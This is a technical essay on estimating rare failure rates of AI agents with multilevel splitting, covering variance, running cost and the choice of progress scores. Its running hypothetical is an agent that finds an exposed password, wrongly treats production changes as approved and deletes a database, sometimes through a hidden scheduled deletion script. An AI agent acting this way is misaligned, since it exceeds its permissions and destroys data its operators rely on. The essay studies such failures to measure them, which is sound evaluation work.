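The failure is too rare to compare, so the test has to use common outcomes, such as whether the agent completes the task, how many turns it takes, how often its tools return errors, and the highest level it reaches. Comparing each clone with its own parent can take far fewer runs than comparing separate groups. With two separate groups whose success rates are near 50%, detecting a difference of five percentage points takes about 1,600 runs per group. With pairs, only those that differ in outcome matter. If 200 of 1,000 pairs differ and restoring has no effect, the parent should be the successful one in about 100 of them, give or take about 7. If the parent succeeded in 130 and the clone in 70, that would be strong evidence that restoring harms the agent.

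The tester should match the conditions of the splitting algorithm by storing snapshots for as long, restoring as many clones at once, and including clones of clones. A few runs without snapshots are also useful, because pausing to take one might cause a timeout.

A test based on common outcomes can still miss the errors that matter most. Clones rebuilt from the password summary might repair the deployment as often as their parents do. To detect the difference, the tester could restore runs just after they found the password and check whether the agent's plan treats changes to production as approved. Among 100 pairs, about ten parents and no clones would have such a plan. Ten disagreements would all go in the same direction by chance only about once in 500 tests. Finding 100 runs with the password takes about 10,000 ordinary runs, but a large splitting computation needs those for its first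 stage anyway.

The tester should start with the checks that need no statistics, because a single mismatch reveals a fault. A clone's first request to the model should match its parent's next request token for token, and its files and list of running processes should match the parent's too. The rebuilt clones in the password example would fail the check on the first request.

Each round of adaptive splitting also provides its own control. Each survivor has already continued from the turn where it first exceeded the threshold, and its clones start from that same turn. The tester can compare how often survivors and clones reach a higher score chosen in advance. If the clones consistently do better or worse across many survivors, they are not restarting from the full state.

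## How a poor progress score increases variance

When clones restart from the full state, a splitting estimate is correct on average with any progress score. But a tester has only a few estimates, sometimes only one, and a poor score can scatter them so widely that none is close to *p*. The usual measure of this scatter is the relative variance, the variance of the estimate divided by *p*². Its square root is the relative error.

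### The best case

Suppose the score is the committor, it changes continuously during a run, and the algorithm retires one of its *N* runs in each round. All runs that have just reached a given level then have the same chance of failing, so it doesn't matter which of them the algorithm copies. Bréhier (2015), in *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm*, studies an idealised version of this case. The number of rounds *J* follows a Poisson distribution (the usual distribution for counts of independent random events) with mean *N* ln(1/*p*). Each round multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/*N*, so the estimate is (1 − 1/*N*)ᴶ. Averaging over *J* gives a mean of exactly *p* and

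$$\text{relative variance} = p^{-1/N} - 1 \approx \frac{\ln(1/p)}{N}$$

If *p* is one in a million, ln(1/*p*) is 13.8, and splitting with 1,000 runs gives a relative error of about 12%. The algorithm also makes about 13,800 clones, so a fair comparison is with 15,000 direct runs, which would have a relative error of about 800%. Because the relative variance of splitting grows with the logarithm of 1/*p*, it only doubles when *p* falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, while that of direct sampling grows by a factor of a million.

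*Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) finds that, in the limit of large *N*, choosing the thresholds from the runs themselves gives the same variance as fixing them in advance at the best possible positions.

Lopes and Lelièvre say that calculations for the ideal case are a useful guide beyond it, but a language agent can't match the ideal case even in principle. A single tool call can raise the committor from 0.001 to 0.1, so runs that have just passed the same threshold may have very different chances of failing. Any score that a tester can compute will also give some runs with different committors the same value.

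### The variance with one level

To see how these differences increase the variance, consider a single fixed level, as in the proof of unbiasedness. A run reaches the level with probability *p*₁. Let *Q* be the committor at the turn when a run first reaches it. *Q* varies between runs and has mean *p*₂, so *p* = *p*₁*p*₂. The tester starts *N* runs, then draws *N* clones at random from the states in which runs reached the level.

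The runs from the prompt are one source of error. Given the states they reached, the expected estimate is an average over the *N* runs, where a run counts as *Q* if it reached the level and as 0 otherwise. This quantity has variance *p*₁E[*Q*²] − *p*² for a single run. Dividing by *Np*² and writing E[*Q*²] as Var(*Q*) + *p*₂² gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-p_1}{p_1} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{p_1\,p_2^2}\right]$$

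The clones are the other source. A clone of a randomly drawn state fails with probability close to *p*₂, so *N* clones add about (1 − *p*₂)/(*Np*₂). In total,

$$\text{relative variance} \approx \frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-p_1}{p_1} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{p_1\,p_2^2} + \frac{1-p_2}{p_2}\right]$$

The outer terms are the variances that direct sampling would have for two separate events with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂. The middle term comes from differences between runs with the same score.

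In the password example, *p*₁ is 0.01 and *p*₂ is 0.0109. The agent misread the message in a tenth of these runs. *Q* is 0.1 for those runs and 0.001 for the rest, so its variance is 0.000882. The three terms are 99, 742 and 91.

| Method | Relative variance | First-stage runs for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 9,170/*N* | 917,000 |
| Splitting when the password is found | 932/*N* | 93,000 |
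| The same, if every run with the password had the same committor | 190/*N* | 19,000 |

Splitting is still far better than direct sampling here, even after allowing for the clones, but the hidden misreading multiplies the variance by almost five.

Making more clones barely helps. Even an unlimited number would remove only the last term, leaving 841/*N*. Among 1,000 ordinary runs, the tester can expect one with both the password and the misreading. Whether there happen to be none, one or three affects the estimate far more than anything the clones do later.

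Calibrating the score doesn't help either. Suppose the tester replaces the yes-or-no score with the projected committor, which is 0.0109 for every run that has found the password. This ranks the runs as before, so the algorithm copies the same runs and the variance is still 932/*N*.

### When the score must rise

Whether a score that detects the misreading removes the middle term depends on when the score rises. Suppose a judge flags the misreading only after the agent has found the password. The tester can then make half the clones from runs with the misreading and half from the others, and adjust the weights accordingly. This reduces the last term from 91 to 29, but the total is still 870/*N* because by then it is too late to produce more runs with the misreading.

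The score has to rise when the agent misreads the message. Suppose this happens in 10% of all runs, whether or not the agent later finds the password. After the misreading, the agent has a 1% chance of finding the password and then a 10% chance of deleting the database, so the committor is 0.001. A run that finds the password without the misreading has the same committor. A good score would put both kinds of run at the same level, which 10.9% of runs reach. The next level would require both the password and the misreading, or the deletion itself. With *N* starts at each of these three stages, the relative variance is about 190/*N*, a fifth of what it was without the extra stage.

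Liu and colleagues derive a variance formula for weighted ensemble that covers any number of checkpoints and bins. In the limit of many partial responses, and in the notation used here, it is

$$\text{relative variance} \approx \frac{1}{Np^2}\sum_{k}\sum_{b}\frac{\pi_{k,b}^2}{\alpha_{k,b}}\left(U_{k,b}+V_{k,b}\right)$$

Here π is the probability that an ordinary response is in bin *b* at checkpoint *k*, and α is the share of copies the algorithm gives to that bin. *V* is the variance of the committor among responses in the bin. *U* measures how much their committors are likely to change at random before the next checkpoint.

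With one checkpoint when the password is found, and all clones made from the runs that found it, this gives the same 932/*N*. Of the 932, 7 comes from *V*, the mixture of dangerous and harmless runs in the bin, and 83 comes from the random continuations of the clones. The remaining 841 is the value of *U* at the start, which is large because the committor changes so much between the prompt and the first checkpoint. A tester who checked only how well the bins separate the runs would therefore miss most of the variance.

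### When splitting gains nothing

Now suppose that 1% of runs reach the level, and that failure is certain for one in 1,000 of these and impossible for the rest. For example, the agent may have scheduled a deletion script early in the run, in a file that doesn't affect the score. The failure probability is 1 in 100,000. The three terms are 99, 99,900 and 999, so the total is about 101,000/*N*, compared with 100,000/*N* for direct sampling. Splitting is slightly worse and also requires running the clones, which only repeat outcomes that were already settled.

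With 1,000 initial runs, about ten reach the level. There is a 99% chance that none of them has the script, in which case the estimate is zero. In most of the remaining repetitions, one of the roughly ten runs has it, so about a tenth of the clones fail and the estimate is about 100 times too high. The estimates average to the right answer over many repetitions, but a single estimate isn't useful.

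Can a bad score do even more damage? Cérou, Delyon and colleagues (2018), in *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, answer this for the adaptive algorithm that replaces one run per round. They assume that paths and scores are continuous, and they let *N* grow without limit. Let *s* be the probability that an ordinary run reaches a given level, and *Q*ₛ the committor of a run when it first gets there. Their result can be written as

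$$N \times \text{relative variance} \;\to\; \ln\frac{1}{p} + \frac{2}{p^2}\int_p^1 s\,\mathrm{Var}(Q_s)\,ds$$

The logarithm is again the term for the ideal case. The integral corresponds to the middle term in the one-level formula and adds up the variance of the committor over all levels. If the score is the committor, every run enters a given level with the same *Q*ₛ, so the integral is zero.

The integral is largest if the committor on entry is always 0 or 1, meaning that whether a run will fail is already determined before the score reflects it. Even then, the total is less than 2(1 − *p*)/*p*, which is twice the figure for direct sampling with the same *N*. Cérou and colleagues contrast this with importance sampling, where a bad choice of sampling distribution can make the variance infinite. The one-level formula has the same upper bound. When *Q* is always 0 or 1, its first two terms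 add up to exactly the figure for direct sampling, and the last term can't be larger than that.

The ceiling applies only to the variance of an estimate, not to the work needed to produce it. It also doesn't apply to weighted ensemble, which resamples at every checkpoint and can add noise each time. With the random bins described earlier, Liu and colleagues' estimates had five to six times the variance of direct sampling, although this figure comes from only 40 repetitions.

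### Two routes around a hill

The hidden difference is often a difference in route, though the formulas represent it as a number. Bréhier and colleagues tested this with a particle that moves over a two-dimensional landscape. At each step, the particle slides downhill and gets a random push. The landscape has two deep wells, near (−1, 0) and (1, 0), with a hill between them. The particle starts beside the left well, at (−0.9, 0). The rare event is that it comes within 0.05 of the bottom of the right well before it comes that close to the bottom of the left one.

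The particle can go round the hill by a lower route, which crosses a single pass near (0, −0.5), or an upper route, which goes through a third, shallower well near (0, 1.5). Bréhier and colleagues compared three scores: the distance from the left well, the closeness to the right well, and the horizontal position. They used 100 runs per repetition and replaced at least one in each round. At the lowest of their three main temperatures, where the random pushes are weakest, they ran six million repetitions. The table compares two of the scores at that temperature.

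| | Distance from the left well | Horizontal position |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitions with a non-zero estimate | 62% | 92% |
| Of these, all successful runs took the upper route | 51% | 0.04% |
| Average estimate in those repetitions | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Of these, all successful runs took the lower route | 48% | 99% |
| Average estimate in those repetitions | 5.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Mean of all repetitions, including zeros | 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |

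The two means agree within their uncertainty, as the unbiasedness theorem predicts. But with horizontal position as the score, about three quarters of the mean comes from the 0.04% of non-zero repetitions that used only the upper route. These repetitions, roughly 2,200 out of six million, give estimates that average about 2,000 times the true probability. A typical repetition uses only the lower route and gives an estimate three to four times too low.

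The upper route is more common. With the distance score, it accounts for 4.6 × 10⁻¹¹ of the total probability of 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹. But a particle on this route must climb before it can move far to the right, so the horizontal score ranks it behind particles heading for the lower pass. The algorithm therefore tends to retire it early, even though it has a better chance of getting across.

Using horizontal position as the score widened the confidence interval only for the upper route, which that score undervalues. The interval for the probability of crossing by that route was 39 times as wide as with the other score, so a tester using horizontal position would need about 1,500 times as many repetitions to get the same precision. For the lower route, the two scores gave similar intervals, with horizontal position's slightly narrower.

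Bréhier and colleagues used a second landscape to test whether the extra route caused the scatter. It has two coordinates, *x* and *y*, and both must switch from −1 to 1. When a strong coupling forces them to switch together, there is only one path, and the estimates from all four scores tested had similar scatter. With a weak coupling, either coordinate can switch first, so there are two equally likely routes. The estimates from the score that measured only *x* then scattered far more than those from the other three. The event was about equally rare in both cases, so they attribute the scatter to the second route rather than to the event's rarity.

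A similar problem arises when an agent fails only if it has both a password and a mistaken belief that it has permission, which it can acquire in either order. A score that records only the password ranks runs that get the password first above equally dangerous runs that form the belief first. Bréhier and colleagues recommend a score for which the relative likelihood of the routes stays about the same from level to level. The committor is a good candidate, but a cruder score can also work if it treats the routes evenly, as the distance from the left well does without using any information about the hill or the passes.

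### Why a few repetitions carry the average

An estimator has a heavy tail if rare, very large values contribute much of its mean. When Bréhier and colleagues left out the 100 largest of their six million estimates, the mean fell by about 10% when the progress score was distance from the left well, by 77% when it was horizontal position, and by 90% when it was closeness to the right well.

These large estimates come from runs that keep a large weight. With 100 runs and one replaced per round, each round multiplies the weight by 0.99. If all the final runs succeed, an estimate of 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ corresponds to about 2,460 rounds and one of 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ to about 1,570. So when a run on the upper route survives the early rounds, its descendants can reach the target about 900 rounds sooner, while the weight is still much larger.

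The same thing happens in the password example with a small *N*. Suppose each repetition starts 100 runs, and the tester makes so many clones that the last stage adds almost no noise. In 37% of repetitions, no run finds the password and the estimate is zero. In another 54%, some runs find it but none of them contains the misreading, and the estimate is usually one or two in 100,000, far below the true rate of 10.9 in 100,000. In the remaining 9.5%, at least one run that finds the password also contains the misreading, and the estimate is at least nine times the true rate. These repetitions account for more than 90% of the mean estimate.

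A tester who makes only a few repetitions will therefore usually get an average that is too low. Writers on splitting call this apparent bias. With horizontal position as the score, a batch of 1,000 repetitions has a 69% chance of containing no repetition that used only the upper route. The estimates in such a batch may agree well with each other, since nearly all of them measure the lower route. Bréhier and colleagues found that the measured variance can be far too small for the same reason, so a confidence interval calculated from it may exclude the true value. At a still lower temperature, the intervals from the three scores did not overlap even after six million repetitions.

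Even a perfect score gives a skewed estimate if *p* is small enough for the number of runs. Bréhier proves that if ln(1/*p*) = σ²*N* and *N* grows, the ratio of the estimate to *p* approaches a log-normal distribution, meaning its logarithm is normally distributed. The mean ratio is 1, but the median is exp(−σ²/2). For a probability of one in a million and 14 runs, σ² is about 1, so the median estimate is about 39% too low and 69% of estimates fall below the true value. With 1,000 runs, the median is less than 1% too low. A tester can therefore easily avoid this skew by using more runs, but removing the skew from a neglected route may take far more.

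### Shared ancestry

Many of the current runs at the end of a repetition share their early turns, so the sample of failures is effectively smaller than it may look. Bréhier and colleagues show one repetition, with horizontal position as the score, in which all 20 final runs descended from two of the original 20.

This can happen even with a good score. An original run and all its descendants form a family. In the ideal case, a family is as likely to gain a member as to lose one in any round, so its size changes at random and usually reaches zero. When *N* is large, the standard formula for such a process puts a family's probability of surviving to the end at 1/(1 + ln(1/*p*)). For a failure probability of one in a million, this is about 1 in 15. A repetition with 1,000 runs would therefore end with about 68 families, and one with 20 runs would end with only one or two.

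Shared ancestry increases variance when the inherited turns affect the chance of failure. In the password example, if a family branched after the message arrived, either every clone in it has the misreading or none does. A thousand clones from ten such runs then provide only ten independent observations of whether the misreading occurred.

The two-route experiment shows the same effect. With either score in the table, only about 1% of the non-zero repetitions ended with successful runs on both routes. The distance score did better because about half of its non-zero repetitions found each route. Bréhier and colleagues attribute the scarcity of repetitions that found both routes to the small number of runs, and report that repetitions with more runs do find both.

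### How many runs a bad score needs

In *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models*, Rolland and Simonnet (2014) used almost the same landscape and varied the temperature more widely. At high temperatures, most successful particles take the lower route because it is shorter. At low temperatures, most take the upper route because its highest barrier is 2.32, compared with 2.6 on the lower route. They compared three scores: horizontal position, a distance that gives some weight to vertical movement, and the committor itself, which they could calculate numerically because the landscape has only two dimensions.

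When the score was the committor, the variance of the number of rounds, scaled so that the ideal case gives 1, stayed close to 1 at every temperature. With horizontal position as the score, it was much larger around the temperature where the preferred route changes. Using more runs, up to 50,000 per repetition, did not reduce the scaled variance. More runs still make the estimate more precise, but they don't remove the disadvantage of using horizontal position.

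The results at low temperature are more worrying, because the algorithm almost stopped finding the upper route while the scaled variance with horizontal position returned to about 1, the value for an ideal score. The average number of rounds divided by *N*, which estimates ln(1/*p*), was too high, and the error grew by about 0.25 for each unit of inverse temperature. Rolland and Simonnet point out that this rate is close to 0.28, the difference between the two barriers, which is the rate expected if the algorithm measured only the lower route. At the lowest temperatures, the probability implied by this average was less than a tenth of the true value.

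This is consistent with the unbiasedness theorem, which concerns the average of the estimates rather than of their logarithms. A rare repetition that finds the upper route can greatly raise the average estimate while hardly changing the average number of rounds. But someone who saw only the typical repetitions would see estimates that vary little and are consistently wrong.

The measured durations of the successful paths were also wrong. Particles on the upper route spend a long time in the shallow well, so the true average duration grows exponentially as the temperature falls. With horizontal position as the score, the measured average first followed this growth, then levelled off and fell back to the much shorter time of the lower route. Repetitions with more runs followed the correct curve down to lower temperatures before departing from it. Rolland and Simonnet conclude from a simplified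 three-state model that the number of runs needed to keep the durations equally precise would grow exponentially with the inverse temperature.

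## How a poor progress score increases running time

With a poor score, the tester needs more repetitions, and each repetition can also take longer. The total running time is the number of repetitions multiplied by the average time per repetition, so a tester comparing scores has to consider the time per repetition as well as the variance.

### The work in the ideal case

In the ideal case, where the score is the committor and the algorithm retires one run per round, it makes about *N* ln(1/*p*) clones. With 100 runs and a failure probability of one in a million, that is about 1,380 clones, and the estimate has a relative error of about 38%. Direct sampling would need about 7 million runs for the same error. *Moving Particles* (Walter, 2014) counts the work per failure. If the program keeps redrawing a run above its own previous maximum score, the run fails after ln(1/*p*) redraws on average,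 about 14 here, whereas direct sampling takes a million runs per failure on average.

Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, measure efficiency by multiplying the variance by the work. In the ideal case with large *N*, and with work counted in runs, the product is

$$\text{relative variance} \times \text{runs} \approx \ln\frac1p\left(1+\ln\frac1p\right)$$

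The product of relative variance and work does not depend on *N*, because doubling *N* halves the variance and doubles the work. If *p* is one in a million, the product for splitting is about 205, so an error of 10% (a relative variance of 0.01) takes about 20,500 runs. For direct sampling the product is (1 − *p*)/*p*, or about a million. Splitting loses its advantage once a poor score multiplies its product by the ratio of these two, which is about 18 when *p* is 1 in 1,000, about 100 when it is 1 in 10,000, and about 4,900 when it is one in a million.

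The adaptive method also has to sort the runs, which multiplies the running time by a factor of log *N*, according to *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*. For agents this is negligible, since sorting a few hundred numbers takes far less time than one model call.

### A score that rises too late

Suppose a judge rates every turn 1 until the database is gone and then gives a 10. All the runs that don't fail tie at 1. If none of the *N* runs failed, the algorithm stops in the first round by extinction. If *r* failed, the algorithm retires the rest and replaces them with clones that start from the turn on which a parent failed, so every clone has already failed before it takes a turn of its own. The estimate is *r*/*N*, the same as with direct sampling.

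Breaking the ties at random makes this case worse. The program then clones runs because one of their turns was assigned a high random number, and running the clones uses compute without getting any closer to a failure.

A progress score is usually late for only part of a run. In the first example of splitting, three stages, each passed by 1 run in 100, needed about 90,000 starts for an error of 10%. If the score misses the first milestone, the first two stages merge into one that only 1 run in 10,000 passes, followed by one that 1 in 100 passes. With equal numbers of starts in both stages, the same error takes about 2 million starts. That is more than 20 times as many, almost entirely because enough runs must get past the harder stage.

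### A score that rises with harmless activity

The number of commands an agent runs on the production server is a plausible measure of danger, but it can be highest in harmless runs. Suppose one run in ten is a diagnostic session, in which the agent spends 200 turns reading logs on that server and changes nothing. The other runs last 20 turns and use the server only briefly, but all the failures come from them.

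After a few rounds, the threshold is higher than short runs normally reach, and nearly all the current runs are diagnostic sessions. A clone that starts at turn 10 of a session runs for another 190 turns. A hundred such clones, none of which can fail, take as many turns as 950 ordinary runs. The estimate is still right on average if failed runs never retire, but almost all of its information comes from the first few rounds.

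Even a useful score can have this fault. In the two-route experiment, distance from the starting well was the best score, even though it led to more extinctions. Bréhier and colleagues explain that the shallow well on the upper route has a score of about 1.83, just below the final level of 1.9. Runs settle in that well, and their clones often fall back to the start without raising the score. An agent may get stuck similarly if it repeatedly drafts a destructive command and asks for permission to run it.

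### Thirty turns and few places to restart

An agent that finishes in 30 turns has at most 29 points between turns where a clone can restart. Suppose a search result exposes a password and the score goes from 2 to 8 in one turn. The thresholds at 3 through 7 all restart clones of this run from the same turn, so they add no new starting points. If only one run in 1,000 makes the jump, the tester needs several thousand runs to see it a few times, however finely the judge grades.

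*Splitting for Rare Event Simulation: A Large Deviation Approach to Design and Analysis*, by Dean and Dupuis, provides some evidence of this increase in running time. In one of their four test problems, the process could cross several levels in a single step. They report that this seemed to increase the variance somewhat, and they used 100,000 starts instead of the usual 20,000 to keep the precision comparable.

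If the jump comes from what the model writes, the tester can add restart points inside the turn. Until a tool call runs, the partial text, the context and the unchanged environment are the full state, so a clone can continue from the middle of a sentence if the model's interface allows it. This doesn't help when the jump comes from the tool's result, as with the exposed password.

### When the population explodes

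Some versions of splitting fix both the levels and the number of copies in advance. Every run that reaches a new level becomes *R* runs, regardless of how the other runs progress. If a run at one level reaches the next with probability *q*, the expected number of runs is multiplied by *Rq* at each level. With *R* = 10 and *q* = 0.1, this number stays constant. If *q* is actually 0.2, it doubles at each level, and a single starting run becomes about a million runs on average after 20 levels. If *q* is 0.05, it halves at each level, and almost every starting run dies out.

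Dean and Dupuis give a general condition for avoiding the explosion. Take any two states *x* and *y*, let *m* be the number of levels between them, and let *P*(*x* → *y*) be the probability that a run in state *x* goes on to reach *y*. The condition is, roughly,

$$R^{\,m} \times P(x \to y) \le 1$$

If a run has probability *p* of getting from state *x* to state *y*, the levels on the way should split it into at most 1/*p* copies. For a 1 in 100 event, that allows up to 100 copies. Dean and Dupuis call a suitably scaled score that meets this condition a subsolution, after the equation that describes how rare the event is from each state. They prove that, as the event becomes rarer, the number of runs grows more slowly than exponentially if and only if the scaled score is a subsolution. The condition covers every pair of states, including states from which the agent is unlikely to fail, so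 a score can make the number of runs grow exponentially even among runs that are unlikely to fail.

Their example of a natural score that violates the condition involves two queues in series, where customers leaving the first join the second. The rare event is that both queues exceed a length *n* before the system empties. Glasserman and colleagues had already shown that the obvious score, the length of the shorter queue, performs very badly. Suppose customers arrive at a rate of 1 per unit of time, the first server handles 3 and the second handles 2. When the first queue is long and the second is empty, the second tends to grow, because customers join it at a rate of 3 and leave at a rate of 2. The shorter queue therefore gets longer, and the algorithm makes copies at every level, although nothing rare has happened.

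Dean and Dupuis replaced this score with a weighted sum of the two lengths, which does satisfy the condition. For *n* = 30 the true probability is 2.64 × 10⁻²³, and 20,000 starts gave an estimate of 2.66 × 10⁻²³ with a standard error of about 2%.

An agent can behave like the two queues. Once it has administrator access, it may routinely open a database client, list the tables and start a backup. A score that counts these steps as three levels, with ten copies made at each, turns one run into 1,000 without making deletion any more likely.

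The number of runs can't explode like this in adaptive multilevel splitting, because each round makes only as many clones as it retires runs. A bad score usually doesn't add many rounds either, since the number of rounds depends on the logarithm of the estimate. With horizontal position as the score in the two-route experiment, a typical estimate was less than a third of the true probability, which corresponds to only about 5% more rounds. The extra running time comes instead from clones that can't fail, longer clones, and the additional repetitions needed to average out the variance.

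### What a clone costs

For an agent, the number of clones is only a rough measure of the resources used. The total includes the tokens the agent reads and writes, the time its tools take, the calls to the judge, and the saving and restoring of states.

Late clones take fewer turns, but each turn requires more computation because the model has a longer context to process. Suppose the context grows by 2,000 tokens a turn. The model then processes 930,000 tokens over 30 turns. A clone that starts after turn 20 takes a third of the turns but processes 510,000 tokens, 55% of the total. Reusing the model's stored computations for the copied text reduces this work, as long as the provider still has them when the clone starts.

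Clones also avoid repeating slow setup work. Liu, Wang and colleagues note that a single attempt at a long coding task may install packages, build software, run test suites and take hours. In their experiments, search that branched from saved states used 32–52% of the tokens that four independent attempts used. Splitting may save less, because their search stops once one branch succeeds, whereas a splitting algorithm must finish every clone.

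A judge that rereads the whole transcript after every turn can use as much compute as the agent. Scoring every fifth turn cuts the judge's compute by about 80%, but leaves fewer places to restart.

Restoring states takes little time with the right system. Dong and colleagues measured 14.2 seconds per restore for a method that copies the files back, restarts the agent and repeats its earlier actions. Two existing sandboxes took 0.4 and 0.6 seconds, and their own DeltaBox took about 2 milliseconds. Restoring 1,380 clones would therefore take more than five hours with the first method, 10 to 15 minutes with the sandboxes and less than three seconds with DeltaBox. If each clone runs for half an hour, even five hours is under 1% of the total machine time.

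### Few retirements or many machines

Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset show that, in the ideal case, retiring one run per round gives the best efficiency. But then only one machine works at a time, and Walter points out that the algorithm can take longer in practice than a less efficient one that runs in parallel. The table shows how much efficiency is lost as *k*, the number of runs retired per round, increases. It applies the formula for equal, independent stages to 100 runs and a failure probability of one in a million, assuming that every round takes half an hour.

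| Runs retired per round | Rounds | Clones | Relative error | Time for one repetition | Runs for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,380 | 1,380 | 38% | 29 days | 22,000 |
| 10 | 131 | 1,310 | 40% | 2.7 days | 22,100 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 47% | 10 hours | 24,100 |
| 90 | 6 | 540 | 82% | 3 hours | 43,300 |

Retiring ten runs at a time is ten times faster than retiring one, and almost as efficient. Retiring half the runs at a time takes only about 10% more runs in total. Each round lasts as long as its slowest clone, so the speed-up is smaller when run lengths vary widely.

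The tester can also run whole repetitions side by side. Bréhier and colleagues recommend many repetitions with few runs each, because independent repetitions don't have to wait for each other. But this advice depends on the variance being inversely proportional to the total number of runs, which is no longer true when *N* is very small. In the ideal case, one repetition with 1,000 runs has a relative variance of 0.0139. The average of ten repetitions with 100 runs each has 0.0148, but the average of 100 repetitions with ten runs each has 0.0298.

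Walter avoids this loss by adding up the clones from all the repetitions and calculating one estimate from the total. In his tests with 1,000 runs altogether, groups of ten or more gave almost the same results as a single group. However, his formula is unbiased only in the ideal case, so a tester with an ordinary judge should average the separate estimates.

With a coarse score, repetitions with a small *N* also end in extinction more often. It is better to first choose an *N* large enough for the hardest step and then spread repetitions over the available machines.

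### Comparing two scores

Changing the score can reduce variance but increase running time. Dean and Dupuis tested two queues that share a waiting room, estimating the probability that the number of customers reaches 50 before the system empties. They used a score that just satisfies their condition, and then the same score scaled down to 93%, which results in fewer copies.

| | Full score | 93% of the score |
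|---|---|---|
| Standard error, relative to the true probability | 5.3% | 8.4% |
| Largest population from a single start | 8,369 | 632 |
| Computing time for 20,000 starts | 95 seconds | 11 seconds |

Scaling the score down multiplies the variance by about 2.6 but divides the running time by 8.6, so the scaled-down score is more than three times as efficient.

For an agent, the cost of the judge can determine which progress score is cheaper to use. In the password example, a score that records only the password has a relative variance of 932/*N*. A score that also detects the misreading early has a relative variance of 190/*N*, but it needs a judge. Suppose that a full run costs ten cents, a clone costs half as much, and searching the transcript for the password is free. Reaching an error of 10% then costs about $14,000 with the password score and about $3,800 with the better score, before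 the cost of judging. If judging a turn costs as much as producing it, the total for the better score is about $7,600, a little more than half the cost of the password score. If judging a turn costs more than about 2.7 times as much as producing it, for example because the tester averages three ratings from an equally expensive model, the password score is cheaper.

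## Which progress scores work for language models

The theory describes what a good progress score should do but doesn't supply one. Most of the evidence about which scores work comes from small models writing short texts. None of the experiments described here involved a tool-using agent, so their results apply to agents only by analogy.

### The ideal score contains the answer

For a single response, we can write down exactly how to compute the ideal score, the committor. Let *x* be the text so far, and π(*u* | *x*) the probability that the model writes the token *u* next. The committor of *x* is the average of the committors one token later:

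$$q(x) = \sum_u \pi(u \mid x)\, q(xu)$$

The ideal score is 1 for a finished response that counts as a failure and 0 for any other finished response. In principle, we could compute it for unfinished responses by working backwards from all the endings, summing over possible continuations weighted by their probabilities. The last value this produces is *p*, the failure probability we want to estimate, so Yang and colleagues conclude that computing the ideal score includes solving the original estimation problem. For an agent, the sum also runs over tool results, whose probabilities nobody knows.

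A tester who had the committor *q* wouldn't need splitting. They could draw each token with probability π(*u* | *x*)*q*(*xu*)/*q*(*x*) instead of π(*u* | *x*). Tokens that rule out the failure would have probability zero, so every response would end in failure. The importance weight of a response would be the product of *q*(*x*)/*q*(*xu*) over its tokens. Everything cancels except the first numerator, *p*, and the last denominator, 1, so a single response would give *p* exactly.

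Yang and colleagues point out that training a model on ordinary runs to predict the committor is also a rare-event problem, because only one run in 1/*p* fails. By the time ordinary runs have produced 100 failures, the fraction that failed already gives an estimate of *p* with a relative error of about 10%.

This is less of an obstacle for splitting than it sounds, because the adaptive algorithm uses only the order of the scores. The tester only needs to know which of two runs is closer to failure, and may be able to find out with a checklist or a judge even if no one has seen a failure. Weighted ensemble doesn't need an order, and Liu and colleagues note that its score only has to separate partial responses with different chances of ending in failure.

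### Four substitutes

| Score | What it uses | What it can miss | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestones | Chosen events in the log or environment | Routes and mistaken beliefs that nobody listed | Knowledge of how the failure happens |
| Judge's rating | The transcript so far | Danger that doesn't look dangerous yet | A model call for each rating |
| Activations | The model's internal processing of its context | Anything outside the context | Access to the model's internals |
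| Trained predictor | Any inputs the tester chooses | Routes absent from the training data | Failures, or common events that lead to them |

Milestones are quick and easy to check. In the password example, a program can search the transcript for the password, and a tester who knows about the misreading can add it as a second milestone. Counting completed milestones is usually safer than requiring a fixed order. With counting, a run that misreads the message first and a run that finds the password first both score 1, so the algorithm doesn't favour either route. But no way of counting milestones will reveal a misreading the tester hasn't thought of.

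A judge can notice things that the tester didn't list, but its rating of the text so far may describe the present instead of the future. Liu and colleagues explain that a harm score mainly measures how much the text already shows the behaviour, and that early on it gives similar values to responses that will turn out very differently. An agent's note that "the user approved changes to production" looks harmless until the agent has the means to make such changes. So it is probably better to ask the judge how likely the run is to end in deletion than how harmful the transcript looks, though the experiments described here did not compare the two questions.

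Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer while it processes its context. They may indicate where a response is heading before the text makes it obvious, so Liu and colleagues tried them as an early score. Their method, which needs no examples of the failure, compresses the activations of each partial response to 32 numbers and sorts the responses into 12 clusters with similar values.

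The clusters have no order, so they work as bins for weighted ensemble but not as a score for adaptive multilevel splitting. To rank runs, the tester would need something like a probe, a small classifier that turns activations into a number, and training a probe again requires examples. Activations also reflect only what is in the model's context, so they contain no information about a background job that will overwrite a file in ten minutes unless the agent has read something about it.

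### Learning to predict a failure

The best-known trained predictors for language models are the twist functions in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024). A twist function uses the text so far to estimate the expected value of a quantity that depends on the finished response. If that quantity is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the ideal twist function is the committor.

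Zhao and colleagues use the learned twist function to steer generation. If the function were exact, the partial responses at every step would have the same distribution as the beginnings of responses that end in the target event. Like other forms of importance sampling, this method requires weights, and errors in the twist function can make them very uneven. The same function could instead serve as a progress score in splitting.

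Training is still the hard part because, as Yang and colleagues observe, the usual way of training twist functions for a yes-or-no event requires examples of that event. One remedy is to train on more common events first. In the version of the password example where 10% of all runs contain the misreading, 10,000 ordinary runs include about 1,000 with the misreading, 100 with the password, ten with both and one that deletes the database. A predictor can first learn from the runs with either the password or the misreading, and splitting can then produce more runs with both.

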